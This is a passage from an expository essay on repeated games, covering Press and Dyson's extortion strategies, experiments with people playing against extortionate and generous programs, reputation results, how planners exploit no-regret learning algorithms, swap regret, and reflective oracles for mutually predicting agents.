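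The player needs to remember only the previous round, which had four possible outcomes, so the strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating next, one for each outcome. A player's surplus is its payoff minus 1, the payoff from mutual defection. In Press and Dyson's example, the player, X, wants a surplus three times that of the opponent, Y. X cooperates with the probabilities in the second column. The third column lists the same probabilities, minus 1 if X cooperated in the last round and unchanged if X defected.

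| Last round | Chance that X cooperates next | Change in X's cooperation | X's surplus minus 3 times Y's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only X cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 | 7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In every row, the last column is 26 times the third. Over many rounds, the changes in X's cooperation have to average zero, because X's rate of cooperation can't keep rising above 1 or falling below 0. The last column must therefore average zero too, which means that X's average surplus is exactly three times Y's. Nothing in this argument depends on how Y chooses its moves. (Press and Dyson prove the general result by choosing X's probabilities so that the determinant of a certain matrix is zero, hence the name.)

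Y can raise its own score only by raising X's three times as much, and it does best by always cooperating. X then cooperates with probability 22/26 after cooperating and 7/26 after defecting, so the fraction c of rounds in which X cooperates satisfies c = (22/26)c + (7/26)(1 − c), which gives c = 7/11. X averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and Y averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Press and Dyson report the same figures.

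| Y's behaviour | Y's average | X's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Cooperates half the time at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

Press and Dyson call this extortion, with an extortion factor of 3. X can choose a higher factor. As the factor rises, the most X can get approaches 4.33, but the most Y can get falls towards 1, so Y has less and less reason to cooperate. With a factor of 1, the two scores are equal, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that ensure this.

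X can also fix Y's average score at any level from 1 to 3, whatever Y does. For example, Y averages exactly 2 if X cooperates with probability 2/3 after mutual cooperation, 0 after Y alone has defected, 2/3 after X alone has defected, and 1/3 after mutual defection. X can't fix its own score in this way.

The paper's title uses "dominate" to mean outscoring an opponent, so it doesn't contradict Axelrod. An extortioner that meets permanent retaliation soon defects and ends up with 1 point a round, where a cooperator would get 3. The hype annoyed the mathematician Mike Shulman enough that he wrote a long explanation, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), in which he also complains of misinterpretation. Press later said in *At Lunch with Freeman Dyson* that the discovery "really was very minor".

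### Why a longer memory doesn't free the victim

Press and Dyson prove that Y can't escape by remembering more rounds than X, even if Y studies the last thousand and X remembers only one. X's next move depends only on the last round, so the scores depend only on how often Y cooperates after each of the four outcomes. If Y cooperates after mutual defection 30% of the time on average, it would get the same result by cooperating then with probability 0.3. For any long-memory strategy, some strategy with X's shorter memory produces the same scores against X.

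The equivalent short strategy depends on who X is, however, so a long memory still helps a player who has to find out. Suppose Y might face either the extortioner or someone who always cooperates. Y should always cooperate with the extortioner and always defect against the other. If Y cooperates for a while and remembers whether the opponent has ever defected, it can soon tell which one it has met. If Y remembers only the last round, it can't tell them apart after a round of mutual cooperation. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) simulated evolving populations with 164 strategies. Strategies with long memories outperformed many that do well when only two players meet, and some evolved strategies used a kind of handshake to recognise their own kind.

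*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes CAPRI, a strategy that bases each move on the previous three rounds. It is one of a small group of strategies called friendly rivals, which cooperate with copies of themselves and which no opponent, not even an extortioner, can outscore in the long run. But strategies that are never outscored, such as constant defection, don't necessarily score the most.

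### Refusing the extortioner's terms

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of victim. One only adjusts its strategy to raise its own score. In their numerical experiments, such a victim always ended up cooperating fully. The other understands that X chose its own strategy and might change it, which makes the game an ultimatum game with X as the proposer.

With an extortion factor of 3, if Y refuses by always defecting, Y loses 0.91 points a round and X loses 2.73. If X gives up and the two then cooperate, Y gets 3 points a round instead of 1.91, a gain of 1.09. Without discounting, Y needs at least nine rounds of mutual cooperation to make up for ten rounds of refusal. But if X has left the program running and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", Y loses 0.91 points every round with no later gain. The program is then like the $9 rock, and Y's best reply again depends on whether its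 opponent can still change.

### People against extortionate and generous programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested how people respond. Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. Each round paid 30 cents each if both players cooperated and 10 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the other player nothing. The students knew neither the number of rounds nor that their opponent was a program.

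Two programs were extortionate and two were generous. The strongly extortionate program had an extortion factor of 3. The strongly generous program's average fell short of 30 cents by three times as much as the student's did. A student could earn the most against each of the four programs by always cooperating.

| Program | Students | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | 19.2 cents |
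| Mildly extortionate | 14 | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | 16 | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs outscored their opponents, as the mathematics requires, but earned less than the generous ones. Judging by the students' total earnings, they averaged about 13 cents a round against the strongly extortionate program and 28 cents against the strongly generous one. A student who always cooperated with the strongly extortionate program could have expected about 19 cents a round, and the program would have earned about 37 cents, nearly twice what it actually earned.

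Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 67.7% with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those playing generous programs. Against strong extortion, cooperating 10 percentage points less reduced a student's earnings by 1.1 cents a round and the program's by 2.9 cents.

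Hilbe and colleagues think a wish for fairness probably played a part, and more than half of the students said equality had affected their decisions. But much of the difference could come from a simpler habit of copying the opponent's last move. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise, and the extortionate programs defected more often. The students also had good reason to resist if they thought they were playing a person who might relent. The programs were fully committed to their strategies, but nobody had told the students, so the commitment was unlikely to be credible.

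*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports a later experiment with the opposite result and suggests that the earlier students had too little opportunity to learn. Hilbe and colleagues had already argued against this explanation, noting that students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complex and offered similar rewards for cooperating.

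People's success at extortion seems to depend on their position. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* gave some players more power than others. In one treatment, powerful players who extorted averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while powerful players who didn't extort and their partners both averaged 22.1. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extorting players earned less than generous ones until the experimenters added a €10 bonus for competitive success, but they didn't become more cooperative when their partners fought back.

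### Extortion among equals

When two extortioners meet, each fixes its surplus at a multiple of the other's. Both can do this only if both surpluses are zero, so each averages only 1. In a population of extortioners with a factor of 3, a rare player who always cooperates averages 1.91, more than the extortioners do. Extortioners also can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players, because they get 1 against tit-for-tat while tit-for-tat players get 3 against one another.

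If the population contains only extortioners and constant cooperators, it settles where the two types earn the same. With a share e of extortioners, an extortioner averages e + 3.73(1 − e) and a cooperator averages 1.91e + 3(1 − e). These are equal when e is 4/9, and everyone then averages about 2.52. But a constant defector can invade this mixture, because it gets 5 from cooperators and 1 from extortioners, for an average of 3.22.

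*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) analyses such populations in general. Hilbe and colleagues, summarising later research, report that more cooperative strategies easily replace extortion and that evolution may eventually favour generous ones. Extortion can last if extortioners stick to their strategy or change it more slowly than their opponents do, since slow adaptation then works like a commitment. This can happen, for instance, when extortioners belong to a separate population that evolves more slowly.

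### Reputation with impatient and patient opponents

Extortion and reputation both work only against an opponent who adapts. Suppose a patient player meets a new opponent in every round, and each opponent knows how the player has behaved so far but cares only about its own round. A reputation doesn't help the player in the prisoner's dilemma, because each opponent will defect regardless, but a reputation for going straight helps a great deal in Chicken.

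*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proves that in such games, a sufficiently patient player can get at least almost its Stackelberg payoff, the payoff it could secure by committing first, in every Nash equilibrium. This holds if opponents give any positive probability to the player's being a type that always takes the action it would most like to commit to. Without that doubt about the player's type, a wide range of equilibrium payoffs is possible, as Manea's MIT lecture slides, *Reputation*, explain.

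The Chicken payoffs used earlier illustrate the argument. Row gets 1 if only Column swerves and −10 in a crash, and Column swerves if the chance that Row will go straight is above 1/10. Suppose each new Column initially believes there is a 1/500 chance that Row is the type that always goes straight.

1. If Column risks going straight, it must think the chance that Row will go straight is at most 1/10.
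2. Row goes straight anyway. The stubborn type was certain to do this, so by Bayes' rule the probability that Row is that type rises at least tenfold, to 1/50 or more.
3. After a second crash, the probability is at least 1/5. This is above 1/10, so every later Column swerves.

By always going straight, Row therefore crashes at most twice and gets 1 in every other round, even if Row isn't the stubborn type. If both crashes come at the start, Row's discounted average is −1.09 when w is 0.9, which is worse than always swerving. It rises to 0.78 when w is 0.99 and 0.98 when w is 0.999.

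The result has limits even against impatient opponents. It assumes that they best-respond, so Row gains nothing by going straight against a series of drivers who will never swerve. Levine and Fudenberg also have to modify it for some games in which players move in turn, because opponents may never see the behaviour that would build the reputation, just as a shop can't become known for good food if nobody eats there. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games that can end early and finds that the patient player reaches its Stackelberg payoff in them only under stricter conditions.

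An equally patient opponent is harder to influence through reputation. A one-time Column needs to consider only what Row will probably do today. A patient Column may be almost sure that Row will go straight today and still not swerve, because it expects better treatment later if it holds out, or fears worse treatment if it gives in and Row turns out to be an ordinary player. In 1997, the economists Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas studied games in which both players prefer the same outcome and one of them might be a type that always plays its part in it. They showed that if the two are equally patient and that type is unlikely enough, some equilibria still leave the player with the reputation close to its security level.

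Cripps, Eddie Dekel and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 2005 that the guarantee still holds when both players are equally patient in games of strictly conflicting interests, where one player's best outcome leaves the other with only its security level. Chicken is such a game, since the loser's payoff of −1 is also its security level. The guarantee can also hold if the player with the reputation is far more patient than its opponent.

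In these exceptions, only one player might be the stubborn type. If both players are patient and both might be stubborn, some repeated games resemble a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give way first. In such a contest over Chicken's payoffs, players who start with equal reputations each expect about −1 a round, no more than they would get by swerving from the start.

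## Learning algorithms against an opponent that plans around them

A reputation for stubbornness works on opponents who learn from what they have seen. Computer scientists have designed learning algorithms for repeated games with a guarantee that holds against every opponent. This doesn't contradict Axelrod's proof, because the guarantee takes the opponent's moves as given, and an opponent who knows the algorithm can plan its moves around it.

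### What no-regret learning promises

A player's regret is how much higher their total payoff would have been if they had repeated the best single action in every round, against the moves the opponent actually made. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. Multiplicative Weights, a popular example, chooses actions at random in proportion to their weights. After each round, it raises the weights of the actions that would have done well. If total regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and about 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

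Over enough rounds, a no-regret learner playing against the rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock averages nearly the 0.25 a round that always playing paper would earn. Against anyone else, it averages close to 0 or better, because some fixed option at least breaks even against any mixture of past moves. The learner therefore gets very nearly the minimax guarantee and still profits from a weak opponent whose habits don't change.

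### What the opponent would have done instead

The weakness shows up in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Defecting yields exactly 1 more than cooperating against any move, so a player's regret relative to always defecting equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. A no-regret learner must therefore defect in nearly every round. Against tit-for-tat, its average payoff approaches 1, although always cooperating would have given it 2.

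Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain that regret compares the player with an impossible competitor who secretly makes different moves while the opponent keeps reacting to the player's original ones. They write that an algorithm could even keep its regret low by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", that is, by finding and repeating an action that provokes the opponent into making every option as bad as possible.

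They propose measuring policy regret instead. This compares the player's total with what the best fixed action would have earned if the player had really used it from the start and the opponent had reacted to it. Against tit-for-tat, the long-run figures are as follows:

| Player's behaviour | Average payoff | Regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 0 | 1 |
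| Always cooperates | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No algorithm can keep both measures low here, because it would have to defect nearly all the time to keep one low and cooperate nearly all the time to keep the other low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) even says that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

Policy regret is the more sensible measure, but no algorithm can guarantee to keep it low. Arora and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is an opponent against which its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The opponent picks an action that the algorithm chooses first with some probability p > 0. If the player starts with that action, the player loses 1 in every later round, and otherwise loses nothing. The algorithm then loses about p a round on average, while a player who always used some other action would lose nothing. The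 algorithm's ordinary regret is still zero, because from the second round on every action brings the same loss.

As in Axelrod's proof, the damage comes from a first move made without any information. If there are two actions, the algorithm must start with one of them at least half the time, and the opponent can punish that one. An opponent that doesn't know the algorithm can toss a coin to decide which action to punish, and it will still catch any algorithm half the time. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) uses the same construction for games whose state changes as the players act.

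An opponent can also exploit a learner by computing how likely it is to choose each action. Arora and colleagues give an example using EXP3, a standard algorithm for players who see only the payoff of the action they took. The opponent runs a copy of EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it next. EXP3 drifts towards choosing all actions with equal probability and keeps losing. A player who stuck to one action would lose less and less per round, because the copied calculations would lower that action's probability as its losses accumulated.

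### Opponents with short memories

Learning algorithms do much better if the opponent reacts only to the last few rounds. In Arora and colleagues' method, the learner repeats each action for a block of rounds, then judges it by its average payoff over the block. If the blocks are longer than the opponent's memory, then for most of each block the opponent responds as it would to someone who always uses that action.

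Suppose the learner plays against tit-for-tat and makes the same move throughout each block of 100 rounds. A block of cooperation that follows a block of defection earns 0 in the first round and 2 in each of the other 99, an average of 1.98. A block of defection that follows a block of cooperation averages 1.02. The learner can now see that cooperating gives a higher average payoff.

This method works with any no-regret algorithm, and the learner doesn't need to know how long the opponent's memory is, but it is slower. With finitely many actions, Arora and colleagues' bound on policy regret grows like the number of rounds to the power of ⅔. Ignoring constants, that allows regret of 0.01 per round after a million rounds, ten times as much as in the earlier example. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also assumes limited memory, in games where players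 see only part of the situation.

A player with low policy regret can still earn much less than it could have, because Arora and colleagues compare it only with a player who repeats a single action. Against Fortnow and Whang's combination-lock machine, a player who always defects earns 1 a round, while one who finds the right sequence can earn 3. The defector usually has no policy regret, though, because always cooperating would have earned nothing.

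### How a planner exploits a learner

The opponents in these proofs punish the learner even when they gain nothing by it. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) considers a self-interested opponent, the planner, who knows that it faces a no-regret learner. The paper shows that, under mild assumptions about the payoffs, the planner can always average almost its Stackelberg payoff, the most it could get by committing publicly to a mixed strategy. The planner plays that strategy in every round, adjusted slightly to break ties, and the learner comes to best-respond.

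In Chicken, for example, the planner can go straight every time. The learner's payoff in each round is then 9 lower if it goes straight than if it swerves, so a no-regret learner has to swerve in nearly all of them. The planner averages about 1 and the learner about −1. The planner doesn't have to announce its plan or visibly commit to it, for instance by throwing away the steering wheel, because the learner's algorithm will adapt to any move the planner repeats often enough.

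The planner can't do better than this in a zero-sum game, or in any game where the learner has only two actions. If the learner has three actions and its algorithm is mean-based, the planner can sometimes do better. A mean-based algorithm almost never picks an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below the best action's. Multiplicative Weights and commonly used versions of EXP3 are mean-based. In the following example from Deng and colleagues, the planner's payoff is listed first, and 0.01 stands in for a small number that depends on the algorithm.

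| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Planner plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the planner loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no response gives it an expected payoff above 0. The planner's Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0.

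Against a learner, the planner can play Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. Suppose for simplicity that the learner starts with Left and then always plays the action that would have earned the most so far, choosing Right if the two are tied. The table shows what each action would have earned in total.

| Learner's action | After 500 rounds of Top | After 500 more rounds of Bottom |
|---|---|---|
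| Left | 5 | −495 |
| Middle | −500 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left while the planner plays Top. Five rounds after the planner switches, Left has lost its small lead, and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but it is so far behind that it catches up only in the last round. The planner earns 2 in each of the remaining 495 rounds, for an average of 0.99 a round over the whole game.

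The learner earns 0 in total, and no fixed action would have earned more, so it has no regret. But it played Right 495 times against Bottom, when Middle would have earned 1 each time. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. It is the most a player could have gained by replacing every use of each action with some other action, such as every Right with Middle.

Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the planner can't average more than its Stackelberg payoff in the long run. In the rounds where the learner played Right, Right has to be nearly a best response to the planner's average behaviour in those rounds, or the learner would have gained by replacing it. So the planner earns no more in those rounds than it could by committing to that average behaviour and having the learner respond with Right. The same holds for the learner's other actions.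 With two actions, an algorithm without regret also has no swap regret, so the planner's trick works only if the learner has at least three.

A learner can protect itself from this manipulation by using a no-swap-regret algorithm, but the protection may take a long time to become effective. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the planner's payoff can approach the Stackelberg level very slowly as swap regret falls, and games with private information or several moves in sequence require stronger conditions. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) proves that, in a broad class of these games, an algorithm resists manipulation exactly when its profile swap regret vanishes. For several learners facing one planner, *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) constructs algorithms that keep each learner's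 swap regret low and also protect the learners as a group.

Resisting manipulation doesn't help the learner in Chicken. It has no swap regret when it swerves every time, and the planner still gets its Stackelberg payoff of 1.

### When the learner doesn't know what the planner wants

A learner might therefore do better with an algorithm that does have regret. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) ask which algorithm a learner should choose if it knows its own payoffs but not the planner's. The learner commits to an algorithm, and the planner sees it and plays the sequence of moves that maximizes the planner's own payoff over many rounds. One algorithm dominates another if, in the long run, it earns the learner at least as much for every possible set of planner payoffs and more for some.

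The game of Chicken shows why one shouldn't expect a single learning algorithm to be best against every planner. The table compares a no-swap-regret learner with one that always goes straight, against planners with three different aims.

| What the planner wants | No-swap-regret learner gets | Learner that always goes straight gets |
|---|---|---|
| The usual Chicken payoffs | −1 | 1 |
| To make the learner lose | −1 | −10 |
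| To help the learner | 1 | 1 |

No algorithm dominates either learner, so neither dominates the other. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every no-swap-regret algorithm is undominated, and so is the crude rule of always playing one's part in one's favourite outcome. The second result shows that being undominated is a weak guarantee, since that rule crashes in every round against a planner who wants a crash.

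Their proofs treat an algorithm as a menu of the long-run patterns of play that the planner can bring about. Each pattern is described by the share of rounds in which each pair of actions occurs, and the planner picks the one that gives it the highest payoff. A learner can add a pattern to its menu by following a schedule of moves as long as the planner does too, and returning to its original algorithm if the planner deviates. It can't remove patterns as freely, because the menu must contain some response to every mixture of actions the planner could play forever.

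All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, provided the learner's payoffs have no special ties. Every no-regret algorithm's menu includes all the items on this one, so a stronger regret guarantee could not shorten the shared menu.

The extra items on other menus may be good or bad for the learner. Suppose a planner in rock-paper-scissors can make both players choose the same option in every round, with each option coming up a third of the time. The learner gets 0 and has no regret, since any fixed option would also have averaged 0. But it has swap regret, because it would have won the rock rounds by playing paper in them. The learner is better off leaving such patterns off its menu. They give it only its security level, which is the least any item on a no-regret menu gives, so without them the planner will choose something at least as good for the learner.

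Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use this idea to show that Multiplicative Weights is dominated in some games, along with the other algorithms in a family called Follow-the-Regularized-Leader. Their example gives the learner three actions and the planner two, N and Y. These are the learner's payoffs, multiplied by 6 to avoid fractions:

| | Planner plays N | Planner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays A | 0 | 0 |
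| Learner plays B | −1 | 2 |
| Learner plays C | −3 | 3 |

In the first half of the game, the planner plays Y just over two thirds of the time. C has the best record, so the learner plays it and averages about 1. The planner then plays only N. B now has the best record for the rest of the game, so the learner plays it and loses 1 every round. The learner's overall average is about 0, which it could have guaranteed by always playing A. Playing A whenever it played B would have raised that average by about half a point. Another algorithm avoids patterns like this one, does at least as well against every planner, and does better against some.

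The replacement isn't always a no-swap-regret algorithm. A manipulable algorithm can benefit the learner as well as the planner, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite research on contracts where both sides earn more when the learner uses one. But they also cite a 2018 result on auctions by Braverman and colleagues, in which the seller extracts everything the goods are worth to a bidder who uses a mean-based algorithm.

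There are infinitely many undominated algorithms. One way to build one is to start with the no-swap-regret menu and add patterns that have no regret and give the learner more than its security level. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) shows that choosing the best algorithm to commit to is equivalent to choosing the best menu. A learner with some idea of what planners want can therefore choose the menu with the highest expected payoff, but a learner with different expectations may need a different menu.

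### Would a learner keep its algorithm?

All this assumes that the learner is committed to its algorithm while the planner is free to optimise. If both players can choose, a learning algorithm should also be one that its user wouldn't want to abandon. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) argues that many forms of learning fail this test. In many classes of games, if a player's opponents act on their beliefs with little thought for the future, the player has no incentive to do the same, because it can earn more by influencing what they learn.

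*Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) measures a player's incentive to deviate from a learning algorithm as the most it could earn by deviating divided by what it earns by following the algorithm. This ratio can be arbitrarily large for fictitious play, which best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies, and for regret matching, a common no-regret method. The paper also presents two algorithms for which the ratio is 1, so a player gains nothing by deviating, but they require each player to observe the other perfectly. With imperfect observation, no algorithm can keep the ratio below a fixed limit in some classes of games.

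### Predicting someone who is predicting back

Two very capable learners might avoid exploitation by working out each other's whole strategy and best-responding to it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer formalised this idea in 1993. In their model, each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using, a condition known as a "grain of truth". If the players update by Bayes' rule and maximise their expected payoffs, they end up playing an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

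Beliefs that meet this condition are surprisingly hard to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a simple example that does meet it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs cover what the other will do. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, the best response may be a strategy they don't consider. A player who considers a larger set of strategies usually needs one more sophisticated than any in the set to respond well, and the player's beliefs then don't cover an equally sophisticated opponent.

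In matching pennies, two players who each follow a definite rule can't both learn to predict the other's choices, because both would then win every round, which is impossible. In 1997, the economist John Nachbar proved a much more general result. In a large class of repeated games, if each player can learn to predict a rich enough set of strategies, they can't both find their own best responses within the set that their opponent can predict.

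Players in matching pennies could correctly predict each other's odds if both tossed fair coins. But a player who maximises expected payoff is willing to toss a coin only if heads and tails look exactly equally good. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that, because of this, perfectly rational players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other even approximately in some games, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction, the opponent learns from that action, and the opponent's reaction can make the prediction wrong.

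### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Leike and colleagues reply to these impossibility results with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it to find out whether another program's probability of outputting 1 is above some number, such as one half. The other program may query the same oracle, so the oracle has to answer questions about programs whose output depends on its answers.

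A program could query an oracle about whether it is more likely to output 0 or 1, then output the opposite, making any definite answer wrong. A reflective oracle answers this query at random, with equal chances of 0 and 1. The program then outputs each half the time, so neither output is more likely and neither answer is false. The oracle may randomise only when the true probability equals the one given in the query, here one half, or when the program might never produce an output. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that such an oracle exists.

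The strategies that a program with access to this oracle can carry out include every ordinary computable strategy. Leike and colleagues prove that they also include the best responses to suitable beliefs about strategies in the same class. A player can therefore have beliefs with a grain of truth about opponents who reason just as it does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that this holds even if the environment contains other Bayesian agents "of equal power".

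The matching pennies argument fails here because an indifferent player can follow the oracle's random answer. A best response that doesn't randomise always exists, but typically no program with the oracle can carry it out, so a player can't use the oracle to work out which side its opponent's coin will show. The solution assumes that all players use the same oracle and that nobody can foresee its random answers, much as the minimax guarantee requires a coin that the opponent can't predict.

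The Bayesian players must also know which game they are playing and that the others are Bayesian too. Otherwise they can keep playing strategies they could improve on. Leike and colleagues describe two players who don't know they are playing matching pennies. The first player, who wins when the pennies match, repeats heads, heads, tails. The second always shows heads, so it wins only a third of the time. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads, and the first could win every round by always showing heads. But each started out almost certain that departing from its plan would bring a payoff of zero forever, so neither ever tries anything else.

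Players who experiment can avoid this trap. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable each currently seems, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. If all the players do this, the probability that each is close to best-responding approaches 1, even if they didn't know the game at the start. They may still be wrong about what would happen in situations that never arise. Unlike Foster and Young's perfectly rational players, they also don't always choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

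No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues show that a program can produce approximations that eventually settle on the right answers, but nobody can tell from the output when they are close enough. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction to games with more than two actions and uses it to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

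Even with the oracle, the players reach only an equilibrium, which may not be one they like. In the simple prisoner's dilemma, two Bayesian players may cooperate forever or end up defecting forever, depending on their beliefs about each other before the first round.
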